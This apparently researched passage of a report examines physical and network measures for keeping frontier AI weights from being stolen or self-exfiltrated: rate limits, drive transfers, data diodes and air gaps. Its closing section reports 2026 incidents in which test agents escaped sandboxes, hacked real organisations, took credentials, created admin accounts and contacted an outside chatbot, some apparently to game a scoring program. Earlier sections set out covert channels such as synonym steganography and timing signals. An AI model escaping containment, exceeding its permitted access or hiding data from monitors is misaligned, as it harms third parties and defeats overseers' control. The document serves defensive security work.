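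RAND's examples of limits are much stricter than 1 Mbit/s. It suggests letting out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, for instance by limiting a server to 400 kilobytes an hour. (It gives this as about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 890.) Sending out a terabyte at that rate would take 285 years. Researchers might each receive 1 gigabyte a month to use as they liked, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. But an intruder who took over all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, which is more than the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model and far more than the suggested 1%. A company therefore has to limit the total as well as each person's share.

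The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The arithmetic suggests that the harm depends on how much data the work has to send out. A few hundred people who mostly read text would hardly notice a limit of 1 Mbit/s, but it would be far too low for a system that had to send out images, large datasets or the work of tens of thousands of agents.

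Monitoring makes a given limit more effective. An AI system that used the whole 1 Mbit/s would crowd out other users' answers, and someone would complain. If it used only a tenth of the link to avoid attention, sending the terabyte would take two and a half years, and newer models would probably have overtaken it by then. The draft therefore adds traffic measurement and searches for hidden data, and keeps the hardware limit as a backstop in case they fail.

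The limit also slows an escape through an accidental connection to the internet. At 1 Mbit/s, 450 megabytes can leave the enclave in an hour, compared with 4.5 terabytes at 10 Gbit/s. The limit does not help if the AI system has already assembled a copy of itself on the wider network, where the limit does not apply.

This approach assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they are not, a company needs other controls. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and could be sent out in 31 hours at 1 Mbit/s. A set of changes to a model can be smaller still, and would be enough for a thief who already had the original.

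Research secrets are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. No useful limit on outgoing data would stop those from leaking. The model's answers are also valuable, because someone could train an imitation on them. A 1 Mbit/s link can carry almost 190 billion words in 93 days, which is ample for that. The company has to rely on the air gap around the wider network to counter this threat.

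### The exception for carried drives

Sometimes a company has to move the weights, for example to run the model at a second site. The draft standard requires any transfer too large for the hardware limit to go on encrypted physical media, with "appropriate physical safeguards". This keeps large transfers off the network, but it means a person could carry the entire model out of the building.

A courier carrying a drive can move data much faster than a rate-limited network connection. If the courier takes 12 hours to deliver a full 8 TB drive, the average rate is about 1.5 gigabits per second, or 1,500 times a limit of 1 Mbit/s. The calculation above therefore doesn't cover carried drives. Their safety depends on who has the keys, who has the drive and who approved the trip.

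Thiergart and colleagues don't give a procedure for these transfers, but the accelerators they describe would make a fairly strong one possible:

1. The accelerators at the receiving site prove their identity, using keys that the manufacturer built into them.
2. The sending enclave encrypts the weights so that only those accelerators can decrypt them.
3. Two people approve the transfer, check the drive's serial number and destination, and seal it in a case that shows tampering.
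4. The receiving enclave loads the weights, and two people there watch the drive go into a disintegrator.

A thief who robbed the courier would get nothing useful. It would be more effective to target the list of accelerators that the sending site trusts. If an insider or AI system added an outside machine to that list, the company would encrypt a copy for the thief and deliver it. Staff therefore have to check that each accelerator on the list belongs to the receiving site. Confirming that it is genuine is not enough, since a thief can buy a genuine one.

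The keys also need protection from the AI system. A 256-bit key would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and even under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour it would take less than a third of a second. A rate limit can therefore protect the weights only if the key stays in hardware from which no program can read it.

People checking these transfers can't rely on size, one of their best clues, to spot a suspicious one. Half a terabyte of "test results" should make the second person at a military kiosk suspicious, but that much data is normal for an enclave that regularly ships model weights, and encryption prevents anyone from looking inside. An AI system that scheduled deliveries could add one of its own with correct paperwork, and a courier would carry it. Calling the receiving site on a separate line before each trip would catch an invented destination.

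Under RAND's rules for SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. These rules are workable if a company moves its weights a few times a year. They would be much harder to follow if it moved them every day, as training across several sites could require.

### Training across several sites

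Companies may want to train one model in several data centres because a single site can't get enough electricity. In the usual method, each site works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results before the next step, often within seconds.

For the trillion-parameter model, each set of changes is as large as the weights, 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits. Sending one set over a 1 Mbit/s link would take 194 days, so the method cannot work between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. Their one speculative alternative is for the sites to exchange changes once a day on physical drives.

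If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries. Researchers have trained smaller models with a few hundred steps between exchanges, but the longer the sites work apart, the more their versions of the model diverge. The proposal applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Reinforcement learning may suit the proposal better than ordinary training would, because the sites spend much of their time generating attempts, which they can do separately.

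With three sites, each sending a drive to the other two, couriers would make six deliveries a day. Under a rule like the NSA's, which allows one transfer per device, the company would destroy about 2,200 drives a year. At $889 each, they would cost less than $2 million, which is little for such a company. The bigger problem is security, because people who check the same paperwork six times a day stop reading it, and every delivery would be another chance to lose or divert something as valuable as the model.

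Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the ban on fast links between enclaves is necessary. They ask whether a long-distance line can be safe from the most capable states if it passes through several encryption devices in a row. If it can, the drives become unnecessary. But a fast line out of the building would also help an AI system that had taken over the equipment at one end, so the decision about the ban should not depend only on how well the encryption resists eavesdroppers.

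### What version 0.1 leaves out

The draft gives no figure for the outgoing limit and lists it as an open question. The right figure depends on the model and on how long a company wants a theft to take. Until the draft sets one, a company could install a hardware limit of 10 Gbit/s and claim to follow the draft, even though a terabyte could leave in 13 minutes at that rate.

The draft also has no section on protecting storage media. It adds to NIST's SP 800-53 and covers ten of that catalogue's control families, but not the one for labelling, transporting, restricting and destroying media. For those rules it relies on existing government standards, above all the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information, which a later version will incorporate. The omission fits the draft's focus on measures that take years to prepare, since a company can buy a disintegrator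 in weeks. It is still awkward, because the plan involves sending whole models out on drives.

The most important omission from version 0.1 is any measure specific to AI models that try to copy themselves out, although Thiergart and colleagues name such models as a kind of insider threat. They argue that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a model. The limit on outgoing data, signed code and isolated accelerators do serve both purposes, because they restrain a program directly, but vestibules and escorts matter against a model only if it has human help. A later version could restrict the jobs a model may do, for example by forbidding it to sign code, approve transfers or edit the list of trusted accelerators.

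Ten months before the draft, its lead writer said in a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely. Strong containment, in Thiergart's view, could only give people time to find better solutions.

The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, room or just rack. The company's own security chief would certify the facility, and the draft questions how much such a certificate is worth. A web copy attributed to the SL5 Task Force (2026) is marked as updated on 4 June, but it is still numbered 0.1 and is not on the group's own site.

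### What companies have adopted

AI companies were a long way from SL5 in May 2025. Thiergart estimated then that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She said some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which RAND's SL2 forbids. These were her impressions from working with the companies, which do not publish their security levels.

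Companies had begun to adopt some of the same ideas. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights, without giving a figure, and required two people to authorise access to the weights. As described, the limits relied on detecting unusual traffic and blocking it. Anthropic hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before anyone noticed. This is weaker than the draft's hardware limit, which should work even if nobody notices. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

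Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing to the draft. The acknowledgements state that this does not mean the contributors endorse everything in it. Their involvement is also not evidence that either company has adopted the draft.

More recent work suggests that SL3 was still a goal for the industry in summer 2026. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, breaks that level down into 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months.

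## RAND's secure inference data centre: one-way links and fixed software

On 4 August 2026, three weeks before it published its SL3 controls, RAND proposed a type of data centre that would meet SL5. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a strategy for facilities that only do inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. RAND assumes the attackers are the most advanced states, which might steal the model, tamper with it or misuse it. It wants to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that passes between the model and its users.

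A data centre that only runs inference is much easier to secure than one that also trains models. At a training site, engineers change the code every day, new data arrives constantly and the weights change at every step. An inference site takes in questions and sends out answers using fixed weights, so its designers can leave out most of what an ordinary data centre contains.

It also limits what the building can protect, because the company that trained the model normally keeps copies of the weights on its training systems. A thief would target those systems if they were easier to break into.

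### Starting from what must not happen

Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, had described a design exercise with the same aim in March. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, used a method called STPA, which comes from safety engineering. Instead of listing attacks and adding a defence against each, the designers start with the losses they can't accept, such as a stolen model. They then work out what each part of the system must never do. Comer and Young listed the steps needed to run a model, removed every step and feature they could, and settled on five decisions:

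- The service may be slow and sometimes unavailable.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for this one purpose.
- Few physical items may enter.
- Few people work on site.

They came to treat the data centre as a factory, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". RAND's SL3 framework takes the approach they rejected, giving companies controls to add to their existing systems. That is sensible against criminals, but a general-purpose server has so many features that a state working for years will probably find one that nobody secured.

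The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also favours building security in from the start. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that this is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later. It warns that the AI data centres now planned are not on course to resist attacks by advanced states, and that shortages of power and permits will lead to many of them being built outside the West.

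### How a data diode works

RAND's design divides the facility into separate parts and connects them with data diodes. A data diode is a fibre-optic connection with one strand of glass instead of the usual two, which carry data in opposite directions. The sending side has a light source, such as a laser, and the receiving side has a sensor that turns light into electrical signals. Because the receiving side has nothing that can send light back, a program that controls every computer there still can't reply along the fibre.

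A firewall can also be set to pass data in one direction only, but it is not a data diode. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) points out that an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall's software can change its rules.

One-way links are awkward to use because ordinary network equipment is designed for two-way communication. Many network cards won't transmit unless they detect light from the other end, so people who build their own data diodes shine light into the sending card from a second transmitter beside it. Software for diodes also has to send data without the usual acknowledgements, so it generally adds extra data that lets the receiver repair small errors. If too much is lost to repair, someone has to report the loss to the sender by other means, such as by phone.

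The diode is also useless if anything else connects the two sides. Data could flow back around it through a management network that reaches the computers at both ends, or through a wireless card that someone forgot to remove.

### Why an AI service needs two

Two old models from computer security explain what one-way links can guarantee. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, secrets are safe if no information can leave the system that holds them, even when an attacker controls that system. The Biba model applies the same reasoning to tampering, so a trusted system is safe from less trusted ones if it can't receive anything from them.

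An AI service can't completely block traffic in either direction, because questions have to come in and answers have to go out. Using only an inbound diode would stop the weights from leaving over the network, but it would also block the answers.

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, avoid the problem by putting the user on the inside. Their terminal runs the model itself, receives new data by one-way broadcast or through a diode, and has no link back to any outside network. The user reads the answer on the spot. This suits someone who wants to keep their questions private, but it is a poor way to protect valuable weights, because every terminal contains a copy of the model. (They have applied for a patent on parts of the design.)

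A central facility with distant users therefore needs at least two one-way links, one inbound and one outbound. Together they still form a loop, so an attacker can keep sending questions and reading answers, as any customer can. On a normal server, an attacker who breaks in can use a single connection both to control the machine and to download files. With two one-way links, an attacker who took over the machine that receives questions could not get the weights out through it, because no data could flow back to it, and one who took over the machine that delivers answers could not use it to send commands inwards. Everything that leaves has to pass through the outbound link, so designers can concentrate their checks there.

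### One question, from arrival to answer

The simplest facility of this kind would have an intake area for questions, a model area that contains the weights, and a release area for answers. Suppose an analyst at a government agency sends the facility a question.

1. The analyst's computer encrypts the question so that only the model area can read it, and includes a fresh key for encrypting the answer. Websites normally agree on a key by exchanging messages, which one-way links don't allow. The intake area cuts or pads the message to a standard length. It has no weights to lose.
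2. The message crosses the inbound diode. Weights could leave here only if light travelled backwards from a sensor, so the hardware alone prevents it.
3. A small component in the model area decrypts the message, checks that it is plain text of the permitted length and passes it to the model. The weights here have to be readable. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. The other ways out of this area are radio or power signals, a drive and a person, so it needs shielding, machines without ports and a locked door.
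4. A second component checks the answer's length and characters, encrypts it with the analyst's key and sends it through the outbound diode at a fixed time. This is the one boundary that data from the model area must be able to cross, so it is where weights could leave as well.
5. The release area forwards the encrypted answer to the analyst. An intruder here would see only messages that they couldn't read, unless the analyst was an accomplice.

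The fourth step deserves the most attention. If the facility sends one 4-kilobyte answer a second and every character is stolen data, sending out the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model would take about four years. Such answers would be gibberish, which a filter or an honest user would notice. A model could instead hide data in its choice of words, for example by picking one of two synonyms. At one hidden bit per word, sending the copy would take about 177 years. Ten answers a second would cut these times to five months and 18 years, so a bigger service needs stricter checks.

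The timing of answers can carry data too. If the model area could control whether each answer left slightly early or slightly late, it could signal one bit per answer. Sending the weights this way would take more than 100,000 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. Sending answers on a fixed schedule prevents this. Encryption can also leak data, because most methods mix a fresh number into each message and send that number unencrypted. If software in the model area could choose the number, it could put stolen data there, where even an outsider watching the line could read it. Taking the number from a simple counter prevents this.

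*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to remove such hidden signals, including those in timing, in the electrical or optical signal itself and in the headers that network protocols attach to messages. The gateway is meant to let an inspector check what an AI cluster is computing without giving the cluster a secret way to send out results. But an inference facility's outbound link would need much the same filtering.

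Removing every trace of a hidden signal may not be necessary. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that tolerating a few kilobits per second makes protection far cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take more than three years, and the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model would take about 27 years. This is a good argument for weights but, as with the draft SL5 limit, not for keys. Such a leak would also be enough to reveal the analyst's questions, which RAND wants to protect.

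### What a mathematical proof covers

RAND wants engineers to formally verify the protocols that carry data between parts of the facility. To do this, they write down exactly what a component must do, then prove mathematically that its design does this for every possible input. For the component that checks answers, the rule might be that it passes on only letters, digits and punctuation, and never more than 4,096 bytes a second.

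Testing can't establish that. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of possible 4,096-byte messages has almost 10,000 digits. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker needs just one that the tester missed. A proof covers every possible message, including those nobody thought of.

Proofs take a lot of work, so they suit small components. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Australian researchers verified in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. The software that runs a large AI model has millions of lines, some of which the chip makers keep secret. RAND therefore combines formal methods with minimal, purpose-built features and reserves them for the components that need the most assurance. It calls this method "concept-to-circuit" because the method runs from the purpose of the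 facility down to the electronics.

Some evidence suggests that verified components resist real attackers. In a US military research programme, security testers received full control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which used seL4 to separate its compartments. They could crash the compartment but not break out of it.

A proof can still fail to protect the weights. As with Guillotine's hypervisor, the rule that was proved may not cover the threat. For example, a limit on length and characters would still allow stolen weights encoded as letters. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers showed that many processors had timing leaks of the kind that Guillotine's separate cores are meant to prevent, and most software proofs had not covered them. Even if a design is proved correct, the installed chip may not match it, because a state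 could alter the chip at the factory or during delivery.

Such gaps have led to bugs. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems. The bugs were in the assumptions about surrounding software, the written rules and the verification tools.

Formal verification can show even less about the model, because nobody knows how to write down exactly what makes an answer harmless as a rule to prove. It is more realistic to hope to prove something about the barrier around the model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes modern AI as unpredictable but says formal methods could "potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on it. The workshop was still looking for challenges and success stories, so this is more a research aim than an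 established practice.

### Fixed software

Fixed software means that nobody changes the facility's programs while it is in service. AI agents often write and run code, and in 2026 several broke out of the environments meant to confine that code. If the fixed programs in the model area can't run new code, an agent's code has to run outside that area, where there are no weights to steal. The model could then copy itself out only by sending its weights through the outbound link. Models can't normally read their own weights, so it would first have to produce an answer that exploited a flaw in the software handling that answer.

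The same rule makes such a flaw last longer. Companies normally repair security flaws by sending updates over a network, often within days. A facility that can't do this has to stop the service and install new software by hand, or keep running with the flaw. Comer and Young's preference for custom, minimal software helps, because there is less code in which flaws can occur. But an attacker who obtained a copy of the software could study it for years, knowing it would not change.

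Treating an update as a new installation would be safest. Staff would stop the service, erase the weights, install the new programs, check them against a signed copy and load the model again. That way, the weights and the new software would not be in the same place until the checks were complete. This would be a lot of work for a small improvement, so the operator would probably save up changes and make them a few times a year.

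Users of the facility would have to wait for the next installation to get a better model, while users outside could switch to it on the day of its release. If somebody discovered a phrase that made the model ignore its instructions, the operator could block the phrase in the intake area only if the operator was allowed to change that area's software and the software could read the questions.

### Getting the model in and broken parts out

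At a minimum, the model's weights have to cross the data centre's boundary. Staff can carry them in on an encrypted drive and destroy the drive afterwards, or send them through a one-way inbound link (a data diode). A fast diode would deliver the model in under half an hour without anyone having to carry anything in.

The one-way link protects better against theft because no drive crosses the boundary, but an attacker could use it to replace the model. A state that inserted altered weights might make the model give bad advice on certain subjects, which could do more damage than stealing it. The receiving side should therefore calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with one that arrived separately, for example on paper. Staff can then unplug the fibre until the next installation.

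The operator could also keep the weights only in ordinary working memory, so that no retired drive would contain them. Every power cut would then erase the model, and the weights would have to be delivered again, but this is acceptable for a service that is allowed to be intermittent.

Repairs are a harder problem, because technicians bring in tools and spare parts and take out broken ones. One solution is to leave broken servers unrepaired. Microsoft tested this for another reason when it sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years. It reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land, possibly because the cylinder was filled with nitrogen and had no people inside.

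AI accelerators are less suited to this approach. Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model implies that about 9% of its accelerators would have had a serious fault in a year of continuous use. Suppose a facility has ten servers with eight accelerators each, and a server stops working when any of its accelerators fails. The chance that all eight survive a year is 0.91⁸, or 47%, so about five servers would still work after one year and two after two years. Inference may wear out the chips more slowly than training, and software can sometimes work around a failed chip, but the operator would still have to buy many spares at the start or let technicians in.

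If technicians do come in, the safest rule is that no part leaves intact. This applies to circuit boards as well as drives, and it rules out warranty returns. New parts are also a danger, since a replacement network card could contain a hidden radio. Every incoming item therefore needs an inspection, and Comer and Young's limit on physical inputs reduces the number of items to inspect.

It is also difficult to run a data centre with both few people on site and no networking. Data centres usually need few staff because engineers elsewhere can read error messages and restart machines over a network. An outbound diode could send the engineers those messages, but they could not send commands back. The messages would also use part of the outbound link's capacity, and an AI system could hide data in them, so they need the same checks as the system's answers.

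### Who would use it

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. A company could hardly run a popular chatbot this way, because customers expect immediate answers, web searches and regular improvements, and most would not pay extra for protection against foreign spies.

Agents would be slow if the code that carries out their actions ran outside the facility, because each request would leave through one diode and each result would return through the other. A single task may take hundreds of actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and the agent needs the result of each before it can choose the next. With a delay of ten seconds per round trip, 500 actions would add about 83 minutes to the task.

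RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. National security is the clearest case because intelligence analysts already work in rooms without phones or internet access, their questions may be as secret as the model, and they can often wait a minute for an answer.

Emergency response is a less obvious use for a sealed facility. Comer and Young chose a service that tolerates delay and works intermittently, while people dealing with a flood or a cyberattack need answers at once and can't wait for someone to replace a failed server. A sealed facility would be harder for an enemy to disable remotely, which may matter more in a war or a large cyberattack. But an emergency service would need several such sites, each with its own copy of the weights to protect.

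### Whether it could be built now

RAND says that operators could build these facilities today with "proven technologies", although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The facilities' narrower purpose explains at least part of the change, because operators of a data centre used only for inference don't have to secure researchers' daily access to the weights.

The claim is convincing for some parts. Power stations and military networks have used data diodes for decades, and engineers have verified small components for high-risk systems. The claim is weaker for the accelerators. *AI Security Priorities*, published a month earlier, warns that existing protections for data inside a processor were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Guards and walls can partly compensate by keeping attackers too far from the chips to probe them, but they don't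 help if somebody tampered with the chips before delivery.

The facility as a whole would also need testing, even if each part had already been proven. A device for removing hidden signals from the outbound link may still need development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates the cost of a demonstration version of its gateway, which suggests that nobody has built one. RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The peer review of its reports can't find construction faults such as a badly soldered board or a forgotten management cable. Skilled attackers would have to spend months trying to get a dummy model out of a working prototype before anyone could trust the design with a real one.

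## The AI agent breakouts of 2026: isolation by software settings

RAND's sealed facility is still a proposal. In 2026, AI companies trained and tested their models on networked computers and relied mostly on software to keep the models' agents off the internet. Three failures became public between July and September. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations, and an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot.

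### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack software through a known flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent one that OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so it could measure what the models could do.

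Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off compartment on a shared computer, with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed software packages, which OpenAI let them fetch from a server on its internal network. That server could contact the internet, but software rules limited what it would fetch. OpenAI reported in August that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and reached the internet through it from 8 July.

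Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator access to parts of its production systems, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

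Agents had already reached the internet through the same package server on 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. It then blocked the test, cut outgoing network access for this kind of work and later removed the package server from the environment. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the internal model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model. Its longer-term plan includes stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network controls and programs that monitor the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates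 that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. The environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, but Anthropic believed it had none and told the models so.

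The models therefore had no barrier to get past. They were looking for a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network, and they mostly took the real companies they came across for part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

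The models' false belief made the configuration error worse. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Only the internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised this. Anthropic acknowledges that one incident per model is weak evidence of a trend.

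Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on outside partners.

### The training run of 20 September

By September OpenAI had tightened its network rules. One of its most capable models was being trained on a task that required searching for information, and it could read web pages only from a stored copy. But the filtering of DNS, the service computers use to look up internet addresses, had a gap. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot, confirmed that it was getting answers and then sent 18 more questions. Most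 contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

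OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models, and said it would not resume training this model. It also added blocks at two independent layers. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that it restricted DNS queries as well. Training had already been penalising the model for this kind of behaviour, which is a reason to want barriers that work whatever the model has learned.

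### Breaking out and escaping

News reports called several of these incidents escapes, but the word covers very different events. In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In the ordinary sense of these terms, an agent breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to confine it, and breaks in when it enters somebody else's systems. A full escape would leave it running on machines its developer does not control, and insider infiltration would give it hidden or lasting power inside the developer's own network.

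| Incident | Breaking out | Breaking in | Full escape | Insider infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face and elsewhere | None reported | Partly |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Only through a connection left open | Yes, at three organisations | No, according to Anthropic | None reported |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Yes, through a narrow channel | None reported | None reported | None reported |

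The July agents ran programs on Hugging Face's computers, but these programs only carried out instructions from models that were still running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could therefore end the attack by shutting down the models.

The agents came closer to insider infiltration on 19 July, when they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI noticed the activity the same day, and staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

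None of the companies' published accounts describes an AI system copying its own weights, but some rule it out more firmly than others. Anthropic states that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of its three incidents, and that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. OpenAI reports the theft of code, passwords and datasets in July and mentions no copying of weights, but it doesn't expressly rule this out, as it does any effect on customer data. OpenAI also doesn't say in its report whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to the places where it stored weights. The METR and Redwood researchers could not settle the question, because the events of 19 July were outside the scope of their investigation. For September, Business Standard quotes OpenAI's account at length and describes only questions going out and answers coming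 back.

The agents also had little reason to copy themselves. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the July agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at the task it was given. Copying half a terabyte of weights to another company's server would not have helped it pass. The incidents are therefore good evidence that current agents can get through software barriers, but they are little help in estimating how often agents would try to copy themselves out. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a more capable model copying itself to an outside server after leaving its sandbox.

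### Which physical measures would have helped

Removing every drive and USB port from the test machines, or destroying storage media in a disintegrator, would not have changed any of the three incidents, because all the data travelled over networks.

An air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Without a cable to the outside, the package server could not have fetched anything from there, whatever flaws the agents found in it. Removing the only outside link also doesn't require knowing which flaws the software contains. On the rebuilt server, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within two days.

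But the agents could still have used the package server to exchange messages and take over parts of OpenAI's research network, since the server and the network were on the same side of the gap. Preventing that would have required separate machines for separate tests, with no shared server, or at least one that agents could only read from.

A hardware limit on outgoing data would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because instructions to attack a website are short. It would have mattered if the agents had been trying to steal model weights. Twelve days passed between their return to the internet on 8 July and the day OpenAI understood what had happened. At 10 gigabits per second, they could have sent out the whole 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model in the first seven minutes. At 1 megabit per second, they could have sent out about 130 gigabytes in the twelve days, or a quarter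 of the copy. RAND warns that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous, so even the slower limit would have left a narrow margin of safety.

In Anthropic's case, two companies each misunderstood how the network was configured, and the error lasted for months. An air gap is useful here because an engineer can check the servers for outside cables instead of relying on another company's account of its settings. A simpler check would also have worked: trying to open a website from inside the test environment before starting. Anthropic says careful validation of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

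The air gap would have stopped the September agent too, because a DNS service with no outside connection cannot pass on a question. A rate limit would not have stopped it, because the questions were tiny. The channel carried so little data that it was almost useless for copying a model. The agent had set its program to wait up to 19 seconds for a reply. If each message carried 200 bytes and took that long, sending the 4-bit copy would have taken more than 1,500 years. A thousand agents sending at once could have cut this to a year and a half. The channel could still have leaked an encryption key, which fits in a single message.

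### The call for air-gapped testing

Security specialists were calling for air gaps within days of OpenAI's first announcement. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quoted Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Sidhu argued that agents would look for weaknesses in each layer and jump to the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider air-gapping. Both work for firms that sell security services, though the July events support their argument. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* did not go as far, but called the breakout "a classic containment failure" and told organisations to treat test sandboxes as part of their security.

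An air gap restricts some tests more than others. ExploitGym would probably have lost little, because its targets ran on OpenAI's own machines. Staff could have loaded the software packages onto an isolated server beforehand, perhaps through a data diode, and taken the results out on a disc. The main expense would have been hardware. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and all the accelerators running them would have had to be behind the air gap, where they could not serve customers. Part of the environment was in a public cloud, where customers can't physically disconnect the machines.

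An air gap also complicates tests by outsiders. When a company like Irregular tests a model over a network, the weights can stay on the developer's servers. If the test site has no network connection, somebody has to bring the weights there, probably on a drive. The site then has its own copy of the model to guard, and the rules on carrying and destroying drives matter again.

Some tests need the live internet. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. GPT-5.6 Sol then took two actions that the institute had not authorised. A stored library of tools could have replaced the downloads, but an offline test can't measure how well an agent would use the internet in a real attack, so it could make a dangerous model look safer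 than it is. Anthropic asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk. Its own incidents give little support for live access, because it had intended those tests to run offline.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that language models often need full internet access to be useful, so stronger sandboxes can't be the general answer. This is right for products that customers use to search the web or manage accounts, but less convincing for a test in which the developer has switched off the model's safeguards.

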